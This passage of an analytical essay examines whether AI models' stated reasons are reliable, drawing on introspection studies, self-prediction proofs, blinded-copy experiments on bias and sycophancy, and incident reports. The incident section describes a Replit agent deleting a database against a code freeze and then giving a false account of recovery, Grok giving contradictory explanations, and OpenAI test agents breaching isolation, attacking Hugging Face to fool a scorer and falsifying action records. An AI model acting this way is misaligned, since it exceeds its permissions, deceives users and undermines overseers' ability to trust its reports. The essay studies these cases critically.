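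After a model used this tool, its rating fell by an average of 1.17 points. The fall was 0.38 for GPT-5.1 and between 1.38 and 1.52 for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect in all four models, and none in Claude Opus 4.5. The soothing description produced the full fall even when the tool's reply was neutral. In two models, the fall persisted when they were told that such language was cosmetic and that they should base their ratings only on the task. None of the 200 runs succeeded.

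Szeider leaves open whether the ratings report no internal state or accurately report one that a few soothing words can change. Either way, they do not indicate how the work is going. His experiment tested ratings of a state, not reasons for a choice, so it does not show that stated reasons are equally easy to influence. It does give anyone who questions a model a reason to choose their words carefully.

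### A secret choice that nobody had made

In one of these experiments, the models had no earlier choice to report. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) showed two models with published weights a list of ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten.

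A person who answers "number seven" may be reporting a choice she made earlier, but these models could not have been. The text up to the question was the same in every run, so the activations were too. If the model had settled on an option when it wrote "DONE", it would have settled on the same one every time. The answers differed only because the software picked their words at random according to the model's probabilities.

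When Shkolnikov instead wrote into the conversation that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave about 99.9 per cent of their answer probability to 8. So they could stick to a secret choice if it was written in the conversation. A model that wrote its choice in a chain of thought could presumably do the same if it could still read it later.

Once a model had named an option in the conversation, it stuck to that option about 99 per cent of the time, and its explanations matched it. When Shkolnikov had supplied both a choice and a reason beforehand, the models repeated that reason; otherwise, they produced one that fit the choice.

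If an interviewer asked five times which number the model had picked and why, the model might therefore give the same number and compatible reasons every time. It would still be wrong to say it had picked the number at the start, because its first answer was random and the later ones were only consistent with that answer.

### The proposal to trust through questioning

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, argue in an article for Warwick Business School that people nonetheless come to trust one another through consistency under questioning. Since nobody can inspect another person's neurons, people ask for reasons, raise objections and notice whether the answers fit together over time. Chater and Myers accept that people often confabulate their reasons, but think social life still works because people test what they hear.

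They propose treating AI systems the same way, and call this interactive explainability. A user would ask a system to justify what it says, ask what it would say if an assumption changed, compare its answers to related questions, and confront it with contradictions ("but yesterday you said the opposite"). She would do this for as long as she used the system, whereas developers tend to do most of this testing before release.

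Chater and Myers themselves caution that a system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable, or even be trying to deceive the person questioning it. They concede that we have more reason to believe people, who share our kind of mind, and they still want researchers to study the internal workings of powerful systems.

Their proposal has the advantage of needing no access to the network, so customers as well as developers can use it. Mayne and colleagues showed that the stated principle failed in the crash dilemma by changing an assumption, which is one of the probes the proposal lists. But questioning a model differs from questioning a person in ways that affect the result.

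If a user asks GPT-5.2 in the same conversation what it would do with the sexes exchanged, it can reread its remark about swerving and answer to match. She would then hear a consistent principle, even though the answers it gives in separate conversations do not follow it. Starting a new conversation and presenting the second case without comment is a better test. The challenge about yesterday has the opposite problem, because a new conversation usually contains no record of yesterday. A questioner who reveals which answer she prefers will also often get it, as Wu's pressured models show.

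To cross-examine a language model carefully, a user would therefore mostly have to hold separate conversations, word questions neutrally and repeat them. This is closer to an experiment than to the everyday exchange Chater and Myers have in mind, and few users will have the patience for it.

### Where consistent answers come from

Suppose a model says in every conversation that a car should not swerve, and never lets one swerve. Its answers might agree for different reasons.

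A model may keep to a principle it stated early in a conversation because the statement is still in the text it reads before each later answer. Removing the earlier text tests this. If the model's answers then stop agreeing with the principle, as DeepSeek-R1 often stopped keeping to its preference, the agreement came from the transcript. Such consistency can be useful within one long conversation, but it does not protect the next user.

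The model may instead have a stable policy, which means that its weights lead it to decide similar cases in similar ways, even in new conversations. A stable policy makes a system predictable, but it may not be the policy that the model states. For example, a model that always spares the women has a stable policy, but its claim that it follows a rule of not swerving is false.

Commitment to a principle demands more than having a policy. A committed speaker treats a decision that conflicts with her principle as a mistake she has to correct. If someone shows her that she swerved when there were men on the crossing, she has to withdraw that decision, give up the principle, or point to a difference between the cases that she is willing to defend. A model that only has a policy doesn't have this problem, because its second answer is just part of how it behaves.

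A researcher could test for commitment by showing a model its two conflicting answers, having it choose which one to withdraw, and then presenting new dilemmas in which its usual policy and its chosen principle lead to different answers. She would have to compare the results with the model's answers when a user orders it to follow that principle. None of the studies above did this. They measured agreement with earlier text or the stability of a policy.

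### What an inconsistency proves

A reason given for one decision has implications for other cases. If the car should stay on course because swerving is an active harm, it should do so whenever swerving is an active harm and nothing else important has changed. A model that decides differently when the victims are swapped has to explain why, and few explanations are available.

The answer may have been partly random, which a tester can check by repeating both questions. The principle may have been only one consideration, outweighed by another. In the crash dilemma, the other consideration would have to be the sex of the victims, since nothing else changed, and neither model had mentioned it as a reason. Or the principle may have played no part. A person could also have changed her mind between the two cases, but a model given them in separate conversations has no new information from the time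 between them that could explain the change.

If repetition rules out chance, the inconsistency shows that the stated reason was at best incomplete. To find out which factor was missing, a tester has to change one factor at a time, as the example of the divorced executive shows.

Consistency gives much weaker support. Suppose a tester presents 20 dilemmas with equal numbers of victims, always with men in the car and women on the crossing. A model that refuses to swerve will stay on course all 20 times, and so will a model that spares women. The tester may conclude that the principle has passed 20 tests, but none of them could distinguish the two models. If she swaps the sexes in ten of the dilemmas, the first model still stays on course in all 20, while the second swerves in ten. Consistency is strong evidence for the principle only if the dilemmas include cases in which some other likely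 reason would have led to a different decision, and the tester can include those cases only if she has thought of that reason.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, describes a related failure. He had language models tune software, and compared how often their changes worked with how often they correctly explained the effect. The changes succeeded more often than the explanations, by 31 percentage points, in a setting where the causes were hard to observe, but the explanations did better by 30 points in one where the causes were visible. The explanations were equally coherent in both settings. By "grounding" he means an explanation's fit with the outside world, not its link to the process behind it. But he also requires what philosophers call a basing relation, which holds when someone acts because of the reason she gives. An explanation can be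 coherent and still name the wrong cause, so coherence can't establish that relation.

### From consistent to trustworthy

An argument that consistent reasons make a system trustworthy would have to go something like this:

1. The system's decisions fit its stated reasons across many varied cases.
2. The likeliest explanation is that those reasons govern its decisions.
3. Reasons that have governed its decisions so far will also govern them in new situations.
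4. A system that acts on reasons it states openly deserves trust.

If a system's decisions fit the reasons it stated, a tester can reasonably infer that those reasons govern its decisions, provided she has ruled out other obvious explanations for the fit. The inference is weak if all her cases were alike or came from one conversation. Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that it would often be partly right, since a system's explanations do help to predict its decisions, but wrong often enough to matter.

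A separate risk is that users put pressure on a system in ways that testers may not have tried. A system might also behave differently if it recognises a test, though Mayne and colleagues found at most six clear cases of this in over 145,000 explanations. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 dismissed a crash dilemma as "designed to test susceptibility to bias".

The largest gap is in the last step, because a system's answers can be predictable without being good. With the help of Claude Opus 4.5's explanations, the predictors guessed its answers correctly 81 per cent of the time across the seven datasets, but its own predictions of which employees would leave were right only 48 per cent of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. A system can also apply a bad principle consistently. If a recruiter rejects every woman and openly gives that as her reason, her openness gives applicants clear grounds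 for a complaint but no other benefit.

Consistency therefore supports relying on a system in matters where its reasons are sound and the tests were varied. Trust in Hawley's sense also requires a commitment, and the evidence so far shows only policies. Consistency is still worth demanding, because a system whose decisions do not fit its stated reasons gives people no basis for reliance and no sign of a commitment.

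### When it is right to change one's reasons

A demand for consistency can go too far. Someone who says that a car should never swerve should at least reconsider when she hears of a case in which swerving would kill one person and save five. If she keeps to her principle only because she has already stated it, she is stubborn rather than trustworthy. People also discover that they were wrong about a fact, or that they gave a reason carelessly and do not accept what it implies.

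Her change is a good one if she makes it in response to evidence or an argument, can say what was wrong with her earlier reason, and accepts the consequences for other cases, including decisions she has already made. If a recruiter drops the requirement of five years' experience for a charming applicant, she should also reconsider the applicants she turned down for lacking it.

By this standard, most of the changes in Wu's pressure test were bad, because the experimenter offered only an opinion. A researcher could easily extend the test by giving a model a sound objection to its choice in some conversations and mere insistence in others, both when its first choice was better and when it was worse. If the model changed its answer in 90 of 100 conversations after a sound objection and in 15 of 100 after insistence, that would be evidence that it responds to reasons. If the figures were 92 and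 91, the model would be following the user, and the reason it gave for its new answer would be worth no more than the reason it gave for its first.

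## Systems that predict themselves or consult a copy

A user who wants to know whether a model will follow its principle in the next case has to try the case. It would be quicker if the model could predict its own behavior. People often make such predictions. A recruiter who says "I reject anyone with less than five years' experience" is partly forecasting her own decisions. But there is a short proof that no system, human or artificial, can get every forecast about itself right.

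### A program that does the opposite of what it announces

Suppose an engineer builds a hiring program with two parts, a forecaster and a decider. The forecaster uses the application to predict what the program will decide. The decider receives that prediction and does the opposite.

1. If the forecaster announces "Reject", the decider invites the applicant, so the announcement is false.
2. If the forecaster announces "Invite", the decider rejects him, so the announcement is false again.
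3. The forecaster has to announce one or the other, so the program never announces its decision correctly.

Let a be 1 if the program announces a rejection and 0 if it announces an invitation, and let d be 1 if the decision is a rejection and 0 if it is an invitation. The wiring makes the decision the opposite of the announcement, so d = 1 − a. A correct forecast requires a = d. Together these give a = 1 − a, so a would have to be ½. Since a can only be 0 or 1, neither announcement can be a correct forecast.

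More data or a faster processor would not help the program predict itself, because the argument does not depend on either. An onlooker, however, can predict the program perfectly by waiting for its announcement and expecting the opposite. She can therefore predict it better than it can predict itself, even though privileged access was supposed to give the program the advantage.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even under purely classical mechanics, a calculating machine could not predict all its own future states. In one of his arguments, the machine needs a full description of its present state to predict itself completely, but writing the description changes that state, and so does every correction. The machine falls behind like Tristram Shandy, the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes longer to write his life than to live it. Popper assumed that the machine is physical,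 works at a finite speed and has to finish its prediction before the event.

Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, made a related argument about people in 1960. Suppose a scientist knows the complete state of a recruiter's brain and calculates that she will reject an applicant. If he shows her the calculation and she believes it, her brain is no longer in the state he started from. He may find a new prediction that allows for her believing it, but it is sound only if she does believe it, so she would not be mistaken to doubt it. MacKay concluded that she is never logically required to believe a prediction of her own choice. He assumed that any change in what she believes changes her brain. He did not claim that her choice has no cause, and a scientist who keeps the prediction to himself may be correct.

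Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains her. This holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance plays a part. For example, if a measuring device with eight possible readings sits in a box with an on-off switch, the box as a whole has 16 states, too many for eight readings to tell apart. The argument requires the system to contain something besides the observer. It rules out a complete description, but the device could still report the position of the switch.

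The most general result comes from the physicist David Wolpert, whose *Physical limits of inference* (2007) describes what devices for observing, predicting and remembering have in common. Someone sets the device up, and it ends by answering yes or no. It can infer a quantity if, for every yes-or-no question about that quantity, some way of setting it up guarantees the right answer. If the quantity is the device's own answer, one such question is "Is your answer no?" Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so no set-up can guarantee the right answer. Every device therefore has at least one quantity it cannot infer. Wolpert assumes only that the device is part of the universe it makes inferences about. The proof does not rely on chaos or quantum physics, and it applies even to a device with unlimited computing power.

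His later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), adds that a second device may be able to infer what the first cannot. But two devices cannot each infer the other's answers if people can set them up independently. They could not both succeed if someone set the first to match the second's answer and the second to give the opposite of the first's.

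### What the proofs leave open

These results rule out perfect self-prediction and complete self-description, but few people ask for either. Most programs are not built to contradict their own predictions. If a recruiter says she will reject the next applicant with one year's experience, and does, she has predicted her own behavior correctly.

The contrary program can still give a correct forecast if it is allowed to state a probability. Suppose it announces a chance p of rejection, and the decider then rejects the applicant with probability 1 − p. A forecast of 50 per cent is exactly right, because p then equals 1 − p, but it is not very useful.

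Reports made afterwards also avoid the contradiction, because they can't change what the program did. MYCIN, a medical program that printed the rules it had applied, gave accurate reports of this kind without describing its whole state. The rejected applicant who asks for a reason also wants to know one consideration behind a past decision.

The proofs apply to people as much as to machines, so anyone who argues that an AI system deserves no trust because it can never fully know itself would have to say the same of every doctor and judge. Any case for trusting people more has to rest on how well people and AI systems do in practice, or on their motives and commitments.

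### When ideal communicators should give up

A speaker who knew her own reasons perfectly might still fail to get them across. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model explanation as a search. The explainer knows N concepts, one of which she wants to explain. She shares K of the others with her listener, but does not know which. She tries them one at a time until she finds a shared one, and from there she can lead him to the new one. Both of them are honest and want to succeed, they communicate perfectly, and the listener accepts any chain of steps, however long. On average she needs this many attempts:

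E(T) = N ÷ (K + 1)

If she knows 300 concepts and shares two, she needs 100 attempts on average. If she shares 29, she needs ten.

Each attempt takes time, and each failure suggests that the two have less in common than they hoped. Suppose they start with no idea how much they share, so they treat every possible K as equally likely. The first attempt then has a one in two chance of working. If it fails, the second has a one in three chance, and if that fails, the third has a one in four chance. If a successful explanation is worth the time of ten attempts, they should stop after nine failures, when the chance has fallen to one in 11, even though they may well share a concept they have not reached.

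The model leaves out the listener's ability to say what he did not understand, which makes real explanations easier. It also does not quite support the title, because when an explanation fails, the listener can ignore the explainer instead of trusting her. Truong and colleagues recognise this choice, and they warn that language models may win trust with compelling but spurious explanations. They suggest that developers build independently verified track records in particular fields. That would give people grounds for relying on a system whose reasons they cannot follow, as most patients already do with their doctors.

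### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, devised the test of self-prediction that most later studies follow:

1. Give a model a short task, such as continuing the words "Near the summits of Mount", and record its answer, say "Fuji".
2. In a separate conversation, ask the model what the second character of its answer to that task would be. The correct reply is "u". The model may not write a chain of thought.
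3. Train the model on 30,000 questions of this sort with the correct replies, then test it on kinds of task that were not in the training.
4. Train another model on the same number and mix of examples about the first model, and compare how well the two predict the first.

Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own behaviour from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. Models predicting another model's behaviour did worse than that model did at predicting itself, even when they were more capable.

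| What the models had to predict | Accuracy about itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether Llama 70B changes its answer when asked "Are you sure?" | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

More training did not close the gap for short answers, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent. The self-trained models also predicted their own uncertainty well. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, it should predict a 70 per cent chance that the second letter is "a". Llama's predictions came much closer to such figures after it was trained on its own answers, although the training had shown it only the most likely ones.

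Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it anything about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. So it had not simply memorised how it used to behave, though most of these predictions were still wrong.

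They call this ability introspection, meaning that the model knows facts about itself that a stronger model could not work out from the same training data, which is closer to what "privileged access" means here. They suspect that the model gets these facts by simulating itself, with some layers computing "Fuji", as they would if the model were really answering, and later layers picking out the "u". The computation before a single token is too short to simulate a whole story, so this would explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the length of a reply or the main character of a story they would write.

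If that is how it works, the model predicts what it would do by partly doing it, much as a person asked what she would order might imagine the menu. The prediction would then come from the same computation as the behaviour, but it would not contain a reason. A model that correctly predicts the "u" in "Fuji" may be unable to explain why it would have chosen Fuji over Everest.

### Later results for and against

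The advantage may come from similarity rather than introspection. Models predict other models better the more alike they are, and a model is most like itself. Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore used a stricter comparison. They asked 21 models questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the replies with the probabilities that the models assigned to sentences. To count as introspective, a model's replies had to predict its own probabilities better than the replies of another model with nearly identical knowledge did, and the models failed this test.

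Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes this to each model having access to the abstractions it has learned. He does not think it shows that a model is aware of its own processing. Even if the advantage comes from similarity, it could still be useful to a user, since she rarely has a near-identical second model to ask.

More recent studies have often found no advantage. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model judged claims about the other as well as the other did itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) likewise reports no consistent advantage, and concludes that a model's general ability matters at least as much as whether the behaviour is its own. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports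 that, in the tests it examined, a simple statistical formula matched the models' performance using only the numbers that represent the question before the network processes them. Success on those tests therefore does not require a model to consult anything that happens inside it.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways. When they had only an abstract description, their forecasts were almost uncorrelated with their behaviour (0.04). Reading records of their own past behaviour raised the correlation to 0.19. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, had only the same records to go on and predicted their behaviour better than they did (0.28).

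On the other side, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour, based on tests designed to rule out inference from outside evidence. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage in explanations, and Guo and colleagues found a larger one in models trained to say how a hint had affected them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) calls the evidence mixed.

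The studies may disagree partly because they test different kinds of facts. The second letter of an answer depends on the exact word, so running the computation helps a lot in predicting it, while knowing the model's general habits does not. An outsider can learn from examples how readily a model changes its answer when asked "Are you sure?", and Llama had no advantage in predicting this. The kind of fact can't fully explain the disagreement, because studies of hints have had conflicting results. But the facts that matter most for trust, such as whether a model favours men, look more like general habits, so we should not assume that a model can predict them better than an outsider can.

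### Asking a copy that has not been told

As Binder and colleagues note, anyone who wants to know what a model would do in a simple situation can run it in that situation. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, let models run themselves in this way. They wanted to know whether a model that has learned a person's race and sex can decide as it would have without that knowledge. People are bad at setting aside what they know. Once they know how something turned out, for instance, they misjudge what they would have expected beforehand.

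Christian and Mazor wrote 65 cases, such as loan applications and promotions, in which "yes" is good for the person. They varied the person's sex and race, using four racial categories, to make 520 versions, and also wrote a version of each case that mentioned neither. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the much stronger GPT-4.1, and measured the log-odds of a "yes", ln(p(yes) ÷ p(no)). They then calculated how much each answer differed from the same model's answer to the version without race and sex.

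| What the researchers asked the model to do | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and sex | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what it would have decided if it had not known | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A difference of 1.34 would move an even chance of "yes" to 79 per cent, and one of 3.85 would move it to 98 per cent. Every instruction increased the difference between the models' answers and their real blind decisions, and the difference was largest when the researchers asked for exactly those decisions. The added wording may explain some of this, since almost any extra sentence can shift a model's probabilities.

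The instructions reduced the average differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people after each of the three simple instructions. In a scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favoured men at first and disfavoured them when it tried to answer as if it had not known. Showing the models a redacted version removed the measurable differences between groups, but the individual answers were still far from the blind ones.

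Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a request to a fresh copy of themselves. The models seldom used it on their own initiative. Qwen used it 30 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 24 per cent when told to ignore race and sex, but they almost never used it when told not to discriminate. Their requests were also poorly written. When the models were told to ignore race and sex, 78 per cent of Qwen's requests and 33 per cent of GPT-4.1's contained "he" or "she", which revealed the person's sex. Some requests left out the question, as though the copy had read the earlier conversation.

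To see what the models would do with a proper answer, the researchers wrote correct requests on the models' behalf and gave them the copy's "yes" or "no". They report that both models "overwhelmingly deferred" to the copy. The models' decisions came closer to their blind decisions than under any other method, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

The models deferred less in a second experiment, in which a user described a dispute, such as flatmates quarrelling over the washing-up, and asked whose side the model took. Both models favoured the user. When told not to, GPT-4.1 became biased against the user. When the researchers showed the models the verdict of a copy that did not know which party was the user, GPT-4.1 followed it 79 per cent of the time (83 per cent when it favoured the user and 76 per cent when it did not). For Qwen, the figures were 94 and 89 per cent.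 The paper also gives Qwen an overall rate of 85 per cent, which is inconsistent with those two figures.

Christian and Mazor call the models "knowingly sycophantic" when they overrule the copy in the user's favour. The models did have the copy's unbiased verdict, but they also overruled it fairly often when it favoured the user. Only the difference between the two rates, five to seven percentage points, is therefore evidence of bias, and it does not show that the models decided to flatter the user.

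### Does a copy replace introspection?

A model can test what it would have decided without knowing an applicant's sex by consulting a copy that was not told. A human recruiter can only guess what she would have decided, or ask a colleague, who may have different standards. For this kind of question, consulting a copy is better than introspection because it replaces a guess with an experiment. The request and the copy's answer are also in writing, so an inspector can read them.

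Christian and Mazor expect this advantage to last. A more capable model might be better at simulating, but it would also be more complicated to simulate. Binder's results suggest an exception for very short answers. The copy has to answer directly, because if every copy consulted another copy first, none would ever answer.

However, the method does not produce a reason. If the copy invites an applicant whom the model had rejected, the user learns that his race or sex made a difference, but not which one or why. If both reject him, the user learns that he would probably have been rejected anyway, but not what counted against him. Somebody also has to suspect the right factor and remove every trace of it. A historically Black college on a CV can reveal an applicant's race even after the word "Black" has been deleted, and removing the college may remove something the employer is entitled to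 consider. Christian and Mazor also acknowledge that fairness sometimes requires knowing a fact about a person.

The model also needs no special access to itself, since an employer could send the redacted application to a fresh copy and get the same answer. If the employer knows in advance which information should not count, it would be simpler to remove it before any model sees the file. A model that can consult a copy is more useful when the information comes out during a conversation, as when a user explains which flatmate she is.

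### An answer labelled as the model's own

The model receives the copy's verdict as text that supposedly comes from itself, and such a label can have a large effect. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then showed each model advice from a fictitious second language model and let it answer again. In half the cases the model could see its first answer. In the other half, the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

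Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when that answer was visible and in 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. When its answer was visible and it received no advice, it never changed its answer. In a test with an easy question, where the researchers presented a wrong answer as the model's own, it corrected the answer about three-quarters of the time, so it was not copying blindly.

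When the researchers said that the visible answer came from a different model, the effect disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2 per cent of cases, compared with 31.3 per cent when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model sticks to an answer because it is the model's own. A test of regulative reasons needs this kind of comparison, in which the same words are attributed either to the model or to somebody else. The comparison is not quite clean, because the researchers also told Gemma that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a reason to give its answer less weight. Gemma had also stated no reason for the answer it was keeping.

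Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80 per cent sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time picks the other one. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The model in the example should therefore keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far after supporting advice. Overreacting to opposing advice by that much would lower the example model's confidence to about 37 per cent, and it would switch its answer.

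The model switched its answer less often when it had been confident and more often when the adviser was described as accurate, as a sensible person would. But these results complicate the encouraging findings on blinded copies. A model might follow its copy's verdict because it is labelled as the model's own, or because it contradicts the model's answer, without weighing the applicant's merits again. This does no harm when the copy is right, but the model may also defer to a verdict based on a carelessly written request that omitted half the application.

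## Agents asked to explain an incident

Companies increasingly use agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and post messages. When an agent does damage, its user will probably ask it what happened. She can't repeat the decision a hundred times with one detail changed, as a researcher would, and she may have to act on the answer immediately.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. During a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

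When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries came back empty. According to SFist (2025), it also admitted ignoring an order to show him every proposed change first. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had claimed to have destroyed every version of the database and had told him he could not recover the data with a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state. He then found that the rollback worked.

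Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent's admission about the freeze also matched what Lemkin had reported. But its claims that he could not recover the data and that every version was gone were false. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback also reverses database changes. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Masad said the company had backups, but it also repeats the agent's mistaken claim that no rollback was possible.

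The agent's claim that it "panicked" is harder to assess. Replit could check its logs for empty query results just before the deletion, but these would show only the order of events. People might also expect a programmer who had just wiped a database to blame panic, so the model could have given that explanation without any access to what caused the command. The public evidence neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

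The false claim about the rollback was potentially the most harmful part of the account, because it could have led Lemkin to give up on his data. Checking it required no knowledge of how the agent worked internally. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would have challenged the claim if he had known at the time what he had since learned.

### Conflicting answers about a suspension

On 11 August 2025 the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. When users asked why, Grok told some of them that it was suspended for accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza, according to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025). NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X?* quotes one answer that blamed replies people had seen as antisemitic, and another that denied the suspension and called the screenshot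 a fake. BOOM found that an answer in French blamed statistics on homicide rates by race, and one in Portuguese blamed "bugs or mass reports".

Grok told a reporter from the news agency AFP that an update in July had loosened its filters and led it to write bluntly about Gaza, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*. Some of these answers are compatible, since many users might have reported the remarks about Gaza, but the denial contradicts all the others.

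Musk wrote that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that Grok did not know the reason for it. He was probably right about Grok. Claude 3.5 Haiku had at least done the sum that it misdescribed, but X had suspended Grok, so Grok could not have found the reason even by perfect introspection. It would have needed a statement from X or access to X's records.

The true reason remains unclear. RTHK reported that there was no official explanation, while Gizmodo wrote that X had cited "inappropriate posts". Musk gave an explanation but did not say what the error was. Comparing answers from separate conversations showed that Grok was an unreliable source, but could not show which answer, if any, was correct. A user who asked only once would have received a plausible reason, with no warning that it might be wrong.

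### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into this way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

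OpenAI first said that its models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the tasks, and had looked for secret information to cheat with. Two staff members of METR, which studies the behaviour of AI agents, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main aim seemed to be to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

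Both accounts describe cheating, but METR's explains why answers would have been of limited use to the agents. Many were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, and had worked out what the flag must be. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained illegitimately. They hoped information on Hugging Face would help them fool the scorer.

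As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents were acting on a false belief and could have passed by handing in the flag. An investigator who knew only how the scoring worked would have had trouble guessing this motive, which makes the agents' recorded reasoning especially valuable here.

### How METR inferred the motive

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. To find out why agents joined the attack, it had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents from the hour when the most agents joined. The model could list several reasons for one agent.

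| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the test program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These numbers alone do little to distinguish METR's account from OpenAI's, since almost as many agents were interested in solutions or earlier attempts as in the scorer. When the analysing model assigned each agent one main motive, that motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. METR adds that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

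Still, this is much better evidence than the Replit agent's confession. The agents wrote down their reasons while they were deciding, as people do when they think aloud, rather than in reply to someone asking what had gone wrong. Their messages also affected what other agents did, and METR could trace nearly all of them to the agents that sent them. Although many agents aimed to falsify the record of their actions, they did not seem to be trying to disguise their reasoning.

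A chain of thought can still leave out what determined the model's action. METR could not run the obvious test for this because OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. With access, an investigator could run copies of the model in a closed simulation, tell half of them that no scorer would read their transcripts, and compare how often each half attempted the attack. If both halves attempted it equally often, the reason given in the transcripts would be incomplete at best.

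METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones. It had no time to check the classification of motives in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent or so of the agents, did most of the reading. METR found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified records of actions, though all the falsified records METR found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, but METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

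The agents' candour did not make them safe. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One of these agents then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

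### How people respond to a machine's reasons

Lemkin was not unusually gullible. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a situation, and an AI system's moral verdict with its reasoning. In most cases, they had planted an error in the reasoning. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, whether they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

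| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Left out an important step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradicted itself | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Contained an invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed contradictions and inventions fairly often but missed about 60 per cent of the omissions. Some who reported an omission were probably guessing, since 15.5 per cent reported an error even when the reasoning was sound. Omission is also the main fault in the experiments with exam hints, where models did not mention the hint that had changed their answer. Those omissions should be even harder to notice, because a reader who never sees the hint has nothing to compare the reasoning with.

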